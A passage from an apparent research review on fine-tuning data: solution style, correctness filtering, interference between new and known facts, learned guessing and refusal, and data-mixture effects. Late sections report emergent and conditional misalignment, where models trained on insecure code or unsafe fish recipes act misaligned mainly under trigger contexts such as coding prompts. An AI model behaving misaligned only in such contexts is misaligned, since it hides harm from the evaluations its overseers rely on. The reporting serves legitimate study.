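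### Corrections that made the data less useful

Human and model-written solutions differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which ones matter. In *The Quality-Utility Paradox* (2026), Qian, Yang and colleagues narrowed the comparison by editing a small model's own solutions. They had Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B attempt 100,000 problems eight times each, and kept one correct solution for each of the roughly 34,000 problems it solved. They then told GPT-5.2 to polish these solutions while changing as little as possible. For other versions of the dataset, a stronger model corrected the mistakes while keeping the small model's style.

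The table gives the results of training the small model on each version. The reward score is another model's rating of the data's quality. Perplexity measures how unfamiliar the text is to the small model. It is 1 if the model predicts every token with certainty.

| Solutions | Reward score | Perplexity | Accuracy (DFT) | Accuracy (SFT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The small model's own | 1.47 | 1.52 | 37.06% | 22.74% |
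| Polished by GPT-5.2 | 1.70 | 1.85 | 34.06% | 19.60% |
| From the original dataset | 1.78 | 1.89 | 31.28% | 16.72% |
| GPT-5.2's, from scratch | 1.88 | 2.69 | 30.02% | 23.26% |
| Corrected by GPT-5.2 in the original style | 1.81 | 1.78 | 38.21% | not reported |
| Corrected by Qwen2.5-Math-72B in the original style | 1.37 | 1.46 | 39.12% | not reported |

Polishing the solutions raised the reward score but lowered accuracy by three points, to 34.06%. Correcting them in their original style raised accuracy above that of the unedited solutions, so the corrections were useful. The best result, 39.12%, came from a different editor, so it isn't directly comparable with the 34.06%. But GPT-5.2, which did the polishing, reached 38.21% when told to keep the original style, so the instruction accounts for most of the difference.

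The main results come from dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), which multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model already gives it. For a token with a probability of 0.01, the upward push on its logit is then only about 0.01, instead of 0.99. The model therefore learns little from unfamiliar tokens, so DFT favours the model's own solutions by design. With ordinary fine-tuning, solutions that GPT-5.2 wrote from scratch worked slightly better than the small model's own, and clearly better in DeepSeek-Math 7B (10.5% against 7.5%).

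The harm from polishing is more robust than the full ranking. It appeared with both training methods, and in both the 1.5-billion-parameter model and a 7-billion-parameter one. The size of the harm is uncertain, because the gap in the smaller model ranged from 0.2 to 5.4 points depending on the learning rate and batch size.

Qian and colleagues also discuss research in which stronger teachers did produce better data. In one such project, all the solutions had to follow the same concise format, which would have reduced the differences in style between teachers. They claim that a teacher's better reasoning helps the student as long as the benefit outweighs any harm from the teacher's writing style.

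### Why unfamiliar solutions are hard to learn from

One likely drawback of correct data in an unfamiliar style is that much of the training teaches the model to imitate wording. Suppose a solution has 100 tokens. Five make up a step the model needs to learn, and the model gives each of them a probability of 0.2. Another 75 are routine, with a probability of 0.95 each, and the last 20 are style. In ordinary fine-tuning, each token's push on the model can be measured as one minus its probability, so the important step contributes 4 (5 × 0.8) and the routine tokens contribute 3.75 (75 × 0.05). If the style is familiar, with a probability of 0.9 per token, it adds 2, and the important step makes up 41% of the total. If the style is unfamiliar, with a probability of 0.1 per token, it adds 18, and the important step makes up only 16%.

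Training reinforces the step itself equally in both cases. But all the updates change the same weights, so the larger changes needed to teach the style can disturb abilities the model already had. After training, the model also has to solve problems in a style it has barely practised.

Wording is probably only part of the explanation. In a puzzle about two people's ages, the small model in Qian and colleagues' experiment tried 13, 14, 15 and 16 until one gave a whole number. GPT-5.2's polished version found the age with one line of modular arithmetic. A model that can check four numbers may not be able to do that step, so the shorter solution could teach it to skip work it still needs to do. Du and colleagues noticed a related problem in human solutions, which tend to state a conclusion before the steps that support it. A model generates text in order, so it would have to guess the conclusion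 before working it out. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which reasoning written to justify a known answer made poor training data, even when the answer was correct.

Perplexity measurements also suggest that familiar wording isn't the only factor. Chandra and colleagues had Gemma 27B paraphrase the human solutions to the MATH problems without changing their logic. Accuracy rose from 17% to 20% in the 2B model and from 30% to 37% in a 9B model, where the paraphrases beat every other kind of data. Yet paraphrasing lowered perplexity only from 4.00 to 3.87. Similarly, GPT-5.2's corrections in the original style were less predictable than the small model's own solutions but worked better. Length doesn't explain that result, because these corrections averaged 348 tokens, compared with 335 for the polished solutions and 413 for the originals.

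Developers can use the finding without knowing its cause. *TraceForge* (2026), for example, keeps a strong teacher's answer but generates new reasoning for it in a form natural to the student's model family.

### What a correctness filter removes

Discarding wrong solutions can change a dataset in ways unrelated to correctness. To make Qwen3-4B reason more briefly, Fan and colleagues trained it on 1,000 examples built from its own reasoning. They then trained another copy on only the 421 examples with correct answers. The model trained on all 1,000 examples scored 50.0% on one competition test and 53.3% on another, while the one trained on only the correct examples scored 43.3% and 33.3%.

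They conclude that wrong attempts teach useful habits, such as breaking a problem down and checking intermediate results. But the full set was also more than twice as large as the filtered set. The standard deviation of its example lengths was over four times as high, because the filter had mostly removed long attempts at difficult problems. Training on 421 examples chosen at random would have helped separate the effect of size from that of correctness. Adding correct solutions to the problems that the filter removed would have shown whether the model needed the mistakes or just the harder problems.

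The differences also amount to only two problems out of 30 on the first test and six out of 30 on the second. Both sets shortened the model's reasoning but made it less accurate on the first test, where it had scored 73.3% before this training.

### Where correctness still matters

The clearest evidence that correctness matters comes from comparing correct and flawed examples that are equally familiar to the model. Chandra and colleagues asked Gemma 27B for thoroughly flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false steps. These were about as easy for the 2B model to predict as the correct ones, with a starting loss of 0.59 compared with 0.57. The model scored 23% on MATH after training on correct solutions but 8% after training on flawed ones, below the 12% it scored without any training. When a quarter of the examples were flawed, it scored 18%, about the same as after training on human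 solutions, and the score fell steadily as the flawed share increased.

Correctness also mattered on Countdown, where training on correct answers gave about twice the accuracy of training on wrong ones in all three models tested. Every operation must be right to reach the exact target, so a failed attempt may contain little worth copying. By contrast, a long mathematical solution can have a wrong answer because of one mistake even though most of its steps are correct.

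The developers who worry most about mismatch still check answers. *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* describes running the code and verifying the mathematics in synthetic data, as well as matching its reasoning to the student. Mistakes that are tolerable in reasoning data can also be harmful in other kinds of response. A mistake may make up most of a short piece of medical advice, and fine-tuning on such wrong advice made GPT-4o broadly misaligned.

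## True facts that damage what the model already knew

Training data can make a model less accurate even when every statement in it is true. In experiments with short factual questions, models that learned facts new to them began to get other questions wrong that they had previously answered correctly. Researchers call these errors hallucinations, a word that also covers confident false statements in general. *MixSD* (2026) suggests that distribution mismatch causes this kind of forgetting, but most answers in these experiments are only a few words long, which leaves little room for an unfamiliar style.

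### Sorting facts by what the model knows

To isolate the effect of new facts, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, first tested what a model already knew. They took questions such as "Where is Paris located?" from EntityQuestions, a collection based on the Wikidata database, and put each one to Google's PaLM 2-S in ten different prompts. For each prompt, they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right, and as "highly known" if the most probable answer was right in all ten prompts. They put the remaining facts into two intermediate grades. About 36% of the facts were unknown and 24% highly known.

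They then fine-tuned the model on training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts and tested it on other questions, which it could answer only from its pretraining. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its test accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 passes over the data, when it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. Up to that point, removing the unknown facts from the training set made almost no difference to test accuracy.

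The harm came as the model learned them. A model trained only on unknown facts answered 95.6% of the highly known test questions correctly at its best, but 55.8% after 50 passes. Across all the training sets, test accuracy in percent followed a simple formula, which accounted for 86% of the variation:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

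Here $N$ is the size of the training set, and the other two counts include only the examples the model has learned so far. If half the set is unknown, the formula gives 40.6% when the model has learned only the known half and 36.4% when it has learned everything. The model also got worse at kinds of question missing from the training data. For example, learning where places are could make it worse at naming the founders of organisations.

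### Guessing, storage or interference

The first of three main explanations for these errors is that fine-tuning teaches the model to guess. Each unknown fact trains it to state an answer it has no basis for, so it learns to answer whether or not it has one. Gekhman and colleagues favoured this explanation because the harm spread to unrelated questions. If this explanation is right, equally unknown facts should do equal harm, whatever names they contain.

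A second possibility is that the model runs out of storage and new facts displace old ones. The losses should then grow with the number of new facts and affect old facts of every kind. A third is interference, where learning a new fact changes weights that also store facts with similar internal representations. The losses should then depend on how closely the new facts resemble the old ones.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues tested these predictions in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026). They first repeated the earlier experiment, training Qwen2.5 1.5B on 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones. Accuracy on other highly known facts rose to 93% while the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed stable and ended at 95.8%. In two models with 7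 and 8 billion parameters, final accuracy was 11 to 12 points lower with the unknown facts than without them.

### Invented places

Next, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each one a real country. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Apart from the names, the questions and countries were of the same kind, and the model learned all the new facts in every condition.

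With a million realistic names, accuracy on known facts about real places fell by 39 points. With identifiers instead of names, it fell by at most 4 points at any size from a thousand facts to a million. Replacing the real countries with invented ones hardly changed either result, so the damage depended on the places' names, not on the answers.

The researchers also made intermediate names by replacing one or two pieces of each realistic name with pieces of an identifier. Before training, they used cosine similarity to measure how close the model's representations of each kind of name were to those of real cities. They then trained the model on 10,000 new facts of each kind.

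| Names of the new places | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Realistic, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Realistic, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

This steady rise is strong evidence for interference. Lack of storage is a poor explanation, since a million facts with identifiers did less harm than 10,000 with realistic names. The experiment doesn't show what happens in a model that is nearly full, because a million facts take up little of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Each fact requires choosing one of about 200 countries, which takes about eight bits, so a million facts take about 8 million bits. But most fine-tuning sets contain far fewer new facts, so lack of storage is unlikely to explain the harm they do either.

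The evidence against guessing is less direct. Identifiers look so unlike real names that the model might have learned to guess only when one appears, much as a model can learn to refuse only in certain contexts. A better objection is that a model that has already learned Milan is in Italy can answer without guessing, so a habit of guessing on other questions shouldn't change its answer.

### Why similar names interfere

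Kaplan and colleagues explain interference by treating the model's factual knowledge as an associative memory, which stores pairs of subjects and answers in a single matrix. Each subject $x$ has a vector $k_x$, called its key, and each possible answer $y$ has a vector $u_y$. If $a(x)$ is the stored answer for $x$, the memory and the score it gives to an answer are:

$$W = \sum_x u_{a(x)}\,k_x^{\top}, \qquad s_y(x) = u_y^{\top} W k_x$$

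The model gives the answer with the highest score. One training step on a new subject $j$ adds $\eta\,(u_{a(j)} - \bar u_j)\,k_j^{\top}$ to the matrix, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\bar u_j$ is the average answer vector, weighted by the model's current probabilities. The scores for an old subject $h$ therefore change too:

$$\Delta s_y(h) = \eta\; u_y^{\top}(u_{a(j)} - \bar u_j)\,\times\,(k_j^{\top} k_h)$$

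Like the earlier formula for a training step, this one multiplies a gap between target and prediction by a similarity. Suppose learning "Bergadena is in Greece" raises Greece's score for Bergadena by 4 relative to Italy's, and Italy's score for Milan is 2 higher than Greece's. If the keys for Bergadena and Milan have a similarity of 0.7, Greece's score for Milan rises by 2.8 relative to Italy's, and the model starts to place Milan in Greece. If the similarity is 0.1, the rise is only 0.4, and the model still places Milan in Italy.

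When a model learns many facts, the pushes towards different countries partly cancel, but a random remainder builds up. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that the chance of forgetting an old fact rises as this ratio falls:

$$\frac{m}{\eta\sqrt{S/d}}$$

Here $m$ is the lead of the right answer, $d$ is the number of dimensions in the keys, and $S$ is the sum of the squared similarities between the old subject and all the new ones. Four times as many new facts would double the disturbance, and so would doubling every similarity. The formula also explains why less secure knowledge suffers more. For facts that the 1.5-billion-parameter model had gotten right in only some prompts, accuracy fell about 21 points from its level before fine-tuning, compared with 13 points for highly known facts.

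The sizes of the effects don't fit the account if we use the measured similarities directly. $S$ would be at least 200,000 for a million identifiers with an average similarity of 0.45 and at most 10,000 for 10,000 realistic names, yet the realistic names did more harm. Part of the measured similarity may be common to all names and cause little interference. Kaplan and colleagues present the account as qualitative, meaning it predicts which new facts will do more harm but not how much.

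### Training only some of the weights

The simplest remedy is to leave out facts the model doesn't know, but training only on the facts it knows best can also reduce accuracy. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only on highly known facts, accuracy on weakly known ones fell from about 16% to 5%. Gekhman and colleagues likewise got better overall accuracy by training on facts the model recalled with only some prompts than on facts it recalled with all of them.

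If the fine-tuning data contains new facts, a developer can freeze the weights that would learn them. A language model's attention layers move information between tokens, while its feed-forward layers process each token separately and seem to store many of its factual associations. Kaplan and colleagues trained each type of layer alone on the mixture of known and unknown facts. The table gives the results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

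| Weights trained | New facts learned | Known facts in training | Other known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| All | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| All, without unknown facts | none in the data | 99.9% | 95.8% |

Training only the attention weights taught the model the question format but almost none of the new facts, and the model kept its old ones. Training part of the feed-forward layers gave a result in between. The model learned 24% of the new facts and was 88% accurate on the old ones. The model seems to keep its old facts because it doesn't learn the new ones, and the choice of layer matters because it affects how many it learns. In the two larger models, training all the attention weights did not prevent forgetting, so Kaplan and colleagues had to restrict training to one type of attention matrix.

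### Learning new facts while keeping old ones

Self-distillation is more useful when the developer wants the model to learn the new facts. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model for one pass on known facts, so that it learned the format, and saved a frozen copy. They then trained on the full mixture with an added penalty for moving away from the copy's predictions:

$$L(w) = L_{\text{task}}(w) + \lambda\,\tau^2\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{KL}\!\left(p^{\tau}_{\text{copy},i}\,\middle\|\,p^{\tau}_{w,i}\right)$$

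The first term is the ordinary SFT loss. The second averages the KL divergence between the two models' predictions over the $n$ tokens of the training text. The temperature $\tau$ divides the logits before the model turns them into probabilities, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda$ at 1 and $\tau$ at 0.5, accuracy on old facts ended at 90.8%, about 2 points below its peak, and the model still learned 93.4% of the new facts. The method doesn't require a list of the facts to protect, because it compares the models' predictions on the training examples.

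Limiting changes to the weights worked much less well. Of these methods, LoRA did best in Kaplan and colleagues' tests, with 83.4% on old facts. In a further experiment with invented place names, applying the penalty only to the copy's 76 most probable tokens at each position protected old facts about as well as applying it to the whole vocabulary, while applying it to 76 random tokens gave no protection. This suggests that the penalty works better than limiting weight changes because it preserves the relative probabilities of plausible answers, such as competing countries.

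Ordinary instruction data rarely consists of isolated facts, so Kaplan and colleagues also trained the model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca. They tested each version on 229 questions about facts in that dataset that the original model knew well, and kept the questions out of the training data. With ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy rose from about 82% to 86.9%, then fell to 79.5%. It ended at 85.2% with self-distillation and 86.0% with attention-only training. On a test of general helpfulness, self-distillation did about as well as ordinary fine-tuning, and attention-only training did slightly worse.

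The results are consistent with the controlled experiments, but they are weaker evidence. Under ordinary fine-tuning, the model's score fell by 17 questions from its peak and ended only six questions below the original model's. Each method was run only once.

### Facts the model can no longer reach

A wrong answer doesn't prove that the model has lost the fact. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), fine-tuning on new facts made recall of some old facts collapse and then recover without the model seeing them again. The old facts must have survived in the weights while the model couldn't recall them. Recall then declined again more slowly, so some of the loss may have been permanent.

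Late training on known facts can also restore recall. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, taught Qwen2.5 1.5B about invented people, then fine-tuned it on facts about other people it had never encountered. When they put known facts in the last 20% of the fine-tuning data, the model answered questions about the first group almost as well as if all the fine-tuning data had been known facts. Mixing the same known facts evenly through training helped less. The late examples also improved recall of types of fact they didn't include, such as a person's university, so the benefit didn't come only from repeating the answers.

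Dang and colleagues trace the errors to attention. As the model learned unknown facts, it gave less weight to the person's name in the question, and penalising changes in the attention layers' outputs reduced the errors. In *How do language models learn facts?*, however, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) found that attention patterns stayed stable while old knowledge deteriorated in a much smaller model trained only on invented biographies. A toy network with no attention reproduced the damage. Changes in attention and changes elsewhere in the network may both contribute, in proportions that depend on the model and the task.

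Dang and colleagues also found that training on unknown facts reduced accuracy more on tasks with similar wording but a different meaning (16.6 points) than on tasks with the same meaning but different wording (6.7 points). This could help explain why Gekhman and colleagues saw harm on apparently unrelated questions, since short factual questions share much of their wording.

The share of unknown facts within a type also mattered more than their share of all the training data. When the model didn't know any of the training facts about universities, for example, even a small number of them did severe damage. Keeping facts of the same type that the model already knew in the data reduced the damage considerably.

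### Guessing about unfamiliar subjects

Interference is the best-supported explanation of why a model fails questions it used to answer correctly. Learned guessing better explains why a model invents answers to questions it could never answer.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that a model can reduce its loss on unfamiliar examples without learning the facts, by learning what sort of response they usually have. Its best "blind guess" is the single distribution of responses that minimises the total loss over the unfamiliar examples:

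$$P_{\text{guess}} = \arg\min_{P}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unfamiliar}} L(P, r_i)$$

Here $r_i$ is the training response to example $i$. To test the idea, Kang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. They arranged the data so that the right answers to unfamiliar questions were split evenly between B and C. The less familiar a new question was, the closer the model came to choosing B or C with equal probability. On familiar questions, it still favoured the right answer, whichever letter that was.

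This lets developers control what the model does when it lacks the answer. When the unfamiliar training questions were paired with the response "I don't know", the model gave that response more often as new questions became less familiar. When Kang and colleagues assigned the same number of "I don't know" responses to training questions at random, the model gave that response about equally often at every level of familiarity. As with refusals, the share of training examples in a context that had the response determined how the model behaved in that context, which here was the model's own lack of knowledge.

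The same principle held in reinforcement learning. When a right answer earned a reward of 2, a wrong one −3 and declining 0, guessing had a higher expected reward than declining only if the guess was more than 60% likely to be right. The model learned to decline unfamiliar questions. When declining also earned −3, a guess could do no worse than declining, and the model guessed.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, found a similar effect with ordinary instruction data. They trained three copies of Qwen3 4B on the same prompts, each with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. The model already knew all of the factual claims in the first copy's answers, half of those in the second's, and none of those in the third's. The researchers then asked each copy for biographies of 500 people.

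| Known claims in the training answers | Biographies refused | Share of claims supported | Supported claims in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% | 2,679 |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% | 4,268 |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% | 3,680 |

All three copies trained on the same number of refusals, but only the first learned to refuse often. The answers in its training data contained only factual claims the model could support, so lack of knowledge reliably signaled that it should refuse. In the other two sets, many answers went beyond what the model knew. The comparison isn't perfect because the answers with only unknown claims were shorter, but the difference in refusals is very large. The first copy also gave the fewest supported claims in total.

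*Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) reports that training models to decline questions they were unsure about reduced hallucination, but giving the answers to those questions extra weight in training did not.

### Text the model believes

If training on unfamiliar facts encourages a model to guess, familiar text with some mistakes could be better training data than verified text. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tests this on biographies, plot summaries and medical definitions. The researchers trained three 7-billion-parameter models either on text based on Wikipedia or on the models' own writing. They filtered the models' writing in two ways. One filter kept only claims that the reference text supported. The other used a probe trained to predict whether a claim was true, and the researchers treat its predictions as a measure of what the model believes.

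After training on the verified text, 54.9% of the claims in Mistral 7B's biographies were supported. The share was 69.5% after training on its own writing checked against the reference, and 76.6% after training on the claims it believed. The believed claims were less accurate than the checked ones, yet training on them produced the more accurate model. The researchers kept the number of claims per example equal, so length doesn't explain the difference. For Llama 2's plot summaries, training on verified text reduced the share of supported claims from 47.4% to 25.8%.

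Training a model on its own writing is not enough without a good filter. Becker and colleagues found no improvement when they used a model's unfiltered answers, which contain its mistakes as well as its knowledge. Training on filtered answers also makes models write less. Before it, Mistral's biographies averaged 63 claims, about 19 of them supported. Afterwards, Mistral declined 29% of the requests, and the biographies it did write averaged 10.5 claims, about eight of them supported.

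## Mixture proportions and why the best amount is hard to find

Developers usually fine-tune a model on many kinds of data at once and have to decide how much of each to use. Even if every source is accurate and suits the model, adding one can make the result worse by leaving less room for the others. Suppose a developer is limited to 6,000 examples and takes 1,000 from each of six sources. Adding a seventh source and splitting the same total equally leaves about 857 examples from each, so the original six each lose 14%.

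The loss depends on how much those examples contributed to the model's score. If each doubling of a source's examples adds 2 points, and the gains from the six sources add up, then going from 1,000 examples to 857 loses about 0.4 points per source, or 2.7 points in all. Adding the seventh source improves the score only if it contributes more than 2.7 points.

A developer can also add the new examples without removing any old ones, for a total of 7,000. Each of the six original sources still falls from 16.7% to 14.3% of the data, and the model trains for a sixth more steps. If its behaviour changes, the cause could be the new data, the lower shares of the old data or the longer training. The scan of general instructions in the Brazilian-Portuguese model had this problem.

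### Skills that help each other until data is plentiful

In an early study of skill mixtures, *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data*, Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's first LLaMA models on worked mathematics solutions, programming tasks and general conversations with chatbots. They trained on each source alone and on all three together, using either all of each source or a fraction as small as 1/256. A model trained on the mixture saw as much mathematics as one trained on mathematics alone, with the other two kinds of data added on top.

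The mixture usually gave better results than the single source when 1/256 of each source was used, but worse results when all the data was used. Across three model sizes and three tests, eight of the nine scores were lower with the full mixture. The largest drop was in programming, where the 33-billion-parameter model fell from 26.8% to 18.9%, while mathematics scores fell by less than two points in every model. When examples are scarce, a model can probably learn something useful from almost any of them, such as how to follow an instruction. Once it has plenty of examples of a skill, other data adds less and can still interfere.

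The skills also needed different amounts of data. Conversation improved quickly with about 1,000 examples and slowly after that, whereas mathematics kept improving as the data grew. A proportion that suits a small dataset is therefore unlikely to suit a large one, because extra conversation examples soon help less than extra mathematics examples.

Dong and colleagues concluded that the amount of each kind of data matters more than the ratio between them. They kept the conversations fixed and varied the amount of mathematics and code 256-fold, then did the reverse. This also changed the total amount of data, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of amount from that of ratio. Conversation and mathematics scores barely changed with the amount of the other data, but programming scores fluctuated. Some of the conversations contained code written in a different style from the programming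 tasks, and removing the conversations about code and mathematics reduced the conflict. Sources seem to conflict most when their prompts are similar but their responses differ.

The order of training mattered more than most of the ratios. When the 33-billion-parameter model was trained on mathematics and code first and conversation afterwards, it solved 44.2% of the mathematics problems. Adding 1/256 of the mathematics and code data to the conversation stage raised this to 56.4%, almost the same as training on everything together. The model also scored higher on conversation than it did with that approach, 6.73 out of 10 compared with 6.07.

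### A map of which tasks help which

In *A Helps B While B Hurts A*, Siboni and Rostami (2026) kept the budget fixed and measured how each source affected each task. They had GPT-5-mini turn 110 research papers on motor control and its disorders into eight kinds of exercise: definitions, causal explanations, critiques of a study's methods, "multi-hop" questions that require combining two pieces of evidence, fill-in-the-blank items, term matching, and multiple-choice questions with one or several right answers. They used exercises from the 88 oldest papers for training and those from the 22 newest for testing.

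Each run used 6,000 examples, divided equally among the chosen sources. The researchers always left out the kind of exercise they were going to test, called the target, so any improvement on it had to come from other tasks. In total they did 751 runs on five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. For each target $T$, they fitted a simple additive model:

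$$y_T(M) = \mu_T + \sum_{S \neq T} \beta_{S\to T}\,z_S + \varepsilon$$

Here $y_T(M)$ is the accuracy on the target after training on the set of sources $M$, and $\mu_T$ is a constant. The indicator $z_S$ is 1 if source $S$ is in the mixture and 0 if it isn't, and $\varepsilon$ is the error. The coefficient $\beta_{S\to T}$ estimates how much adding $S$ changes accuracy on $T$ at the same budget, so it includes any accuracy lost because $S$ displaces other examples.

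The researchers mostly report centred effects, which are coefficients minus the average coefficient for the same target. A centred effect is the change from replacing an average source with a given source. The table shows the centred effects involving multi-hop questions in Qwen3-32B, in percentage points.

| Other task | Its effect on multi-hop questions | Effect of multi-hop questions on it |
|---|---|---|
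| Definitions | +5.27 | −1.24 |
| Causal explanations | +2.55 | +10.71 |
| Fill in the blank | +1.27 | +0.50 |
| Term matching | +0.75 | +0.07 |
| Multiple choice, one answer | −0.03 | +0.29 |
| Multiple choice, several answers | −0.09 | +0.69 |
| Critiques | −9.72 | −3.85 |

Without centring, adding definitions to a mixture raised accuracy on multi-hop questions by about 5.1 points, but adding multi-hop questions lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.9 points. One possible reason is that combining evidence requires knowing what the terms mean, whereas writing a definition doesn't require combining evidence. The effects in the two directions differed measurably in 14 of the 28 pairs of tasks in Qwen3-32B and 13 in the Mistral model. They clearly had opposite signs in three pairs in Qwen3-32B and four in the Mistral model.

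Adding critiques lowered accuracy the most. After training on 1,000 examples from each of the six other sources, Qwen3-32B answered 32% of multi-hop questions correctly. With critiques as a seventh source and 857 examples of each, it answered 22% correctly, barely more than the 20% it got without fine-tuning. Displacing examples from the other sources can't explain the ten-point drop, because adding multiple-choice questions with one answer displaced just as many and lowered accuracy by only about 0.2 points on average. Training on critiques must have interfered with answering multi-hop questions, although Siboni and Rostami don't know why.

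To choose a mixture, the researchers kept every source with a positive uncentred coefficient. For multi-hop questions, these were definitions, causal explanations, fill-in-the-blank items and term matching. Accuracy rose to 34%, and almost all of the predicted gain came from leaving out critiques. They had recorded in advance a predicted gain of 9.9 points over using every source, and the actual gain averaged 11.9 points over three runs. In eight such tests across models, targets and two collections of papers, the predictions were off by an average of 2.3 points, while predicting no change would have been off by 6.2.

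The best mixture depended more on the target task than on the model. Choosing a mixture for a single task lowered accuracy on the other tasks by an average of 2.4 points. Mixtures chosen with the 32-billion-parameter model beat using every source in 11 of 12 tests on smaller Qwen3 models.

Choosing the sources most similar to the target was a poor substitute for measuring their effects. When the researchers used similarity to pick five sources for multi-hop questions, the selection included critiques and scored 13 points below their own mixture in Qwen3-32B and 16 points below it in the Mistral model. Similarity can indicate how strong a source's effect will be, but not whether it will help. The same is true of distance from the training data in emergent misalignment.

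These results come from one narrow collection of papers. The effects looked quite different for a second collection, on cancer immunotherapy, but it was much smaller and gave less reliable estimates. The scoring is also crude. For the written tasks, an answer counted as correct if a language model's numerical representation of it was close enough to that of a reference answer written by GPT-5-mini. This method could pass a fluent answer with one wrong step or fail a correct answer in an unusual form.

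The format of the answers also changed with the mixture. In one comparison, 94% of answers were longer than one sentence after training on every source, compared with 0.2% after training on the selected sources. When Siboni and Rostami considered only one-sentence answers, the two largest gains remained, but two others disappeared or reversed. The evidence that critiques do harm is therefore fairly strong, but some of the smaller effects may be changes in style.

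### Why more tasks can help on average

Many studies have found that models do better on unfamiliar tasks after training on more kinds of task. This can happen even when one of the sources is harmful, so the finding doesn't justify including every available source, though developers sometimes treat it as if it does. Suppose three sources each add 3 points to the score on some target and a fourth subtracts 5. The average effect is +1, so mixtures of one, two, three and four sources gain an average of 1, 2, 3 and 4 points. The average score rises steadily with the number of sources, but the best mixture leaves out the fourth source and gains 9 points.

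One might suspect that variety itself adds something, say $\gamma$ points for each source in the mixture. Siboni and Rostami prove that no such experiment can measure this bonus separately when each source may have its own effect. The number of sources is just the sum of the indicators $z_S$, so

$$\sum_S \beta_S z_S + \gamma \sum_S z_S = \sum_S (\beta_S + \gamma)\,z_S$$

The data determine only the sums $\beta_S + \gamma$. In the example, effects of +3, +3, +3 and −5 with no bonus predict the same scores as effects of +2, +2, +2 and −6 with a bonus of 1. A rising graph therefore shows that the average source helps, but not whether a particular source does.

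In the experiments, the choice of sources in the mixture explained 77% of the variation in Qwen3-32B's accuracy on each target, and the number of sources explained 11%. For the Mistral model, the figures were 75% and less than 1%. For definitions, accuracy fell as the number of sources grew, from 32% with one source to 29% with six in Qwen3-32B.

### Mixing good examples with bad ones

Ordinary data can also hide the effect of harmful data without removing it. The models trained on diluted insecure code, for example, seemed aligned until a prompt was about coding. *Conditional misalignment* varied the proportions and found that, without a coding prompt, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% in GPT-4o and 2.1% in GPT-4.1, even when 90% of the data was insecure code and only 10% was helpful conversations. When the prompt asked for answers as a Python string, misalignment rose steadily with the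 share of insecure code.

| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, misaligned answers with the coding prompt | GPT-4.1, misaligned answers with the coding prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Misalignment rose much less than the share of bad data did, especially in GPT-4o. This could be because misalignment depends on the share of bad data within a context, such as programming, more than on the share in the whole dataset. Nearly all the training examples that looked like programming tasks had insecure answers, however many conversations the researchers added. If this explanation is right, adding secure answers to similar programming requests would reduce misalignment more than adding a larger number of conversations.

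The overall rate of misaligned answers rose steadily, but individual questions followed different patterns. When a user offered to grant GPT-4o one wish, misaligned answers were most common at a middle share of insecure code and less common at a higher one. The researchers trained six models at each of three proportions and found a difference too large to plausibly be chance, but they don't have a specific explanation for it. A developer who tested only that question could wrongly conclude that adding more insecure code made the model safer.

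A similar pattern appeared when the good and bad examples had the same format. The researchers trained models on recipes that were unsafe if the dish contained fish and safe otherwise. With 20% unsafe recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but it gave them 8.7% of the time when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip. GPT-4.1 also gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions, and did so more often as the share of unsafe recipes grew. A test with no mention of fish or the sea would therefore have made models trained on lower shares of unsafe recipes look safer than they were.

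### Why the best share changes with the length of training

Because training a large model is expensive, developers often compare mixtures in short runs and use the best one for the full run. This can fail badly when one of the sources is small. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, studied this problem in pretraining. They mixed WikiText, about 117 million tokens of carefully written Wikipedia articles, with a much larger collection of web pages, and looked for the mixture that made a model best at predicting new WikiText. The table gives the results for a model with 1.17 billion parameters, and the last column follows from the other two.

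| Length of training, in tokens | Best share of WikiText | Passes over WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| 234 million | 100% | 2.0 |
| 468 million | 70% | 2.8 |
| 935 million | 30% | 2.4 |
| 1.87 billion | 30% | 4.8 |
| 3.74 billion | 15% | 4.8 |

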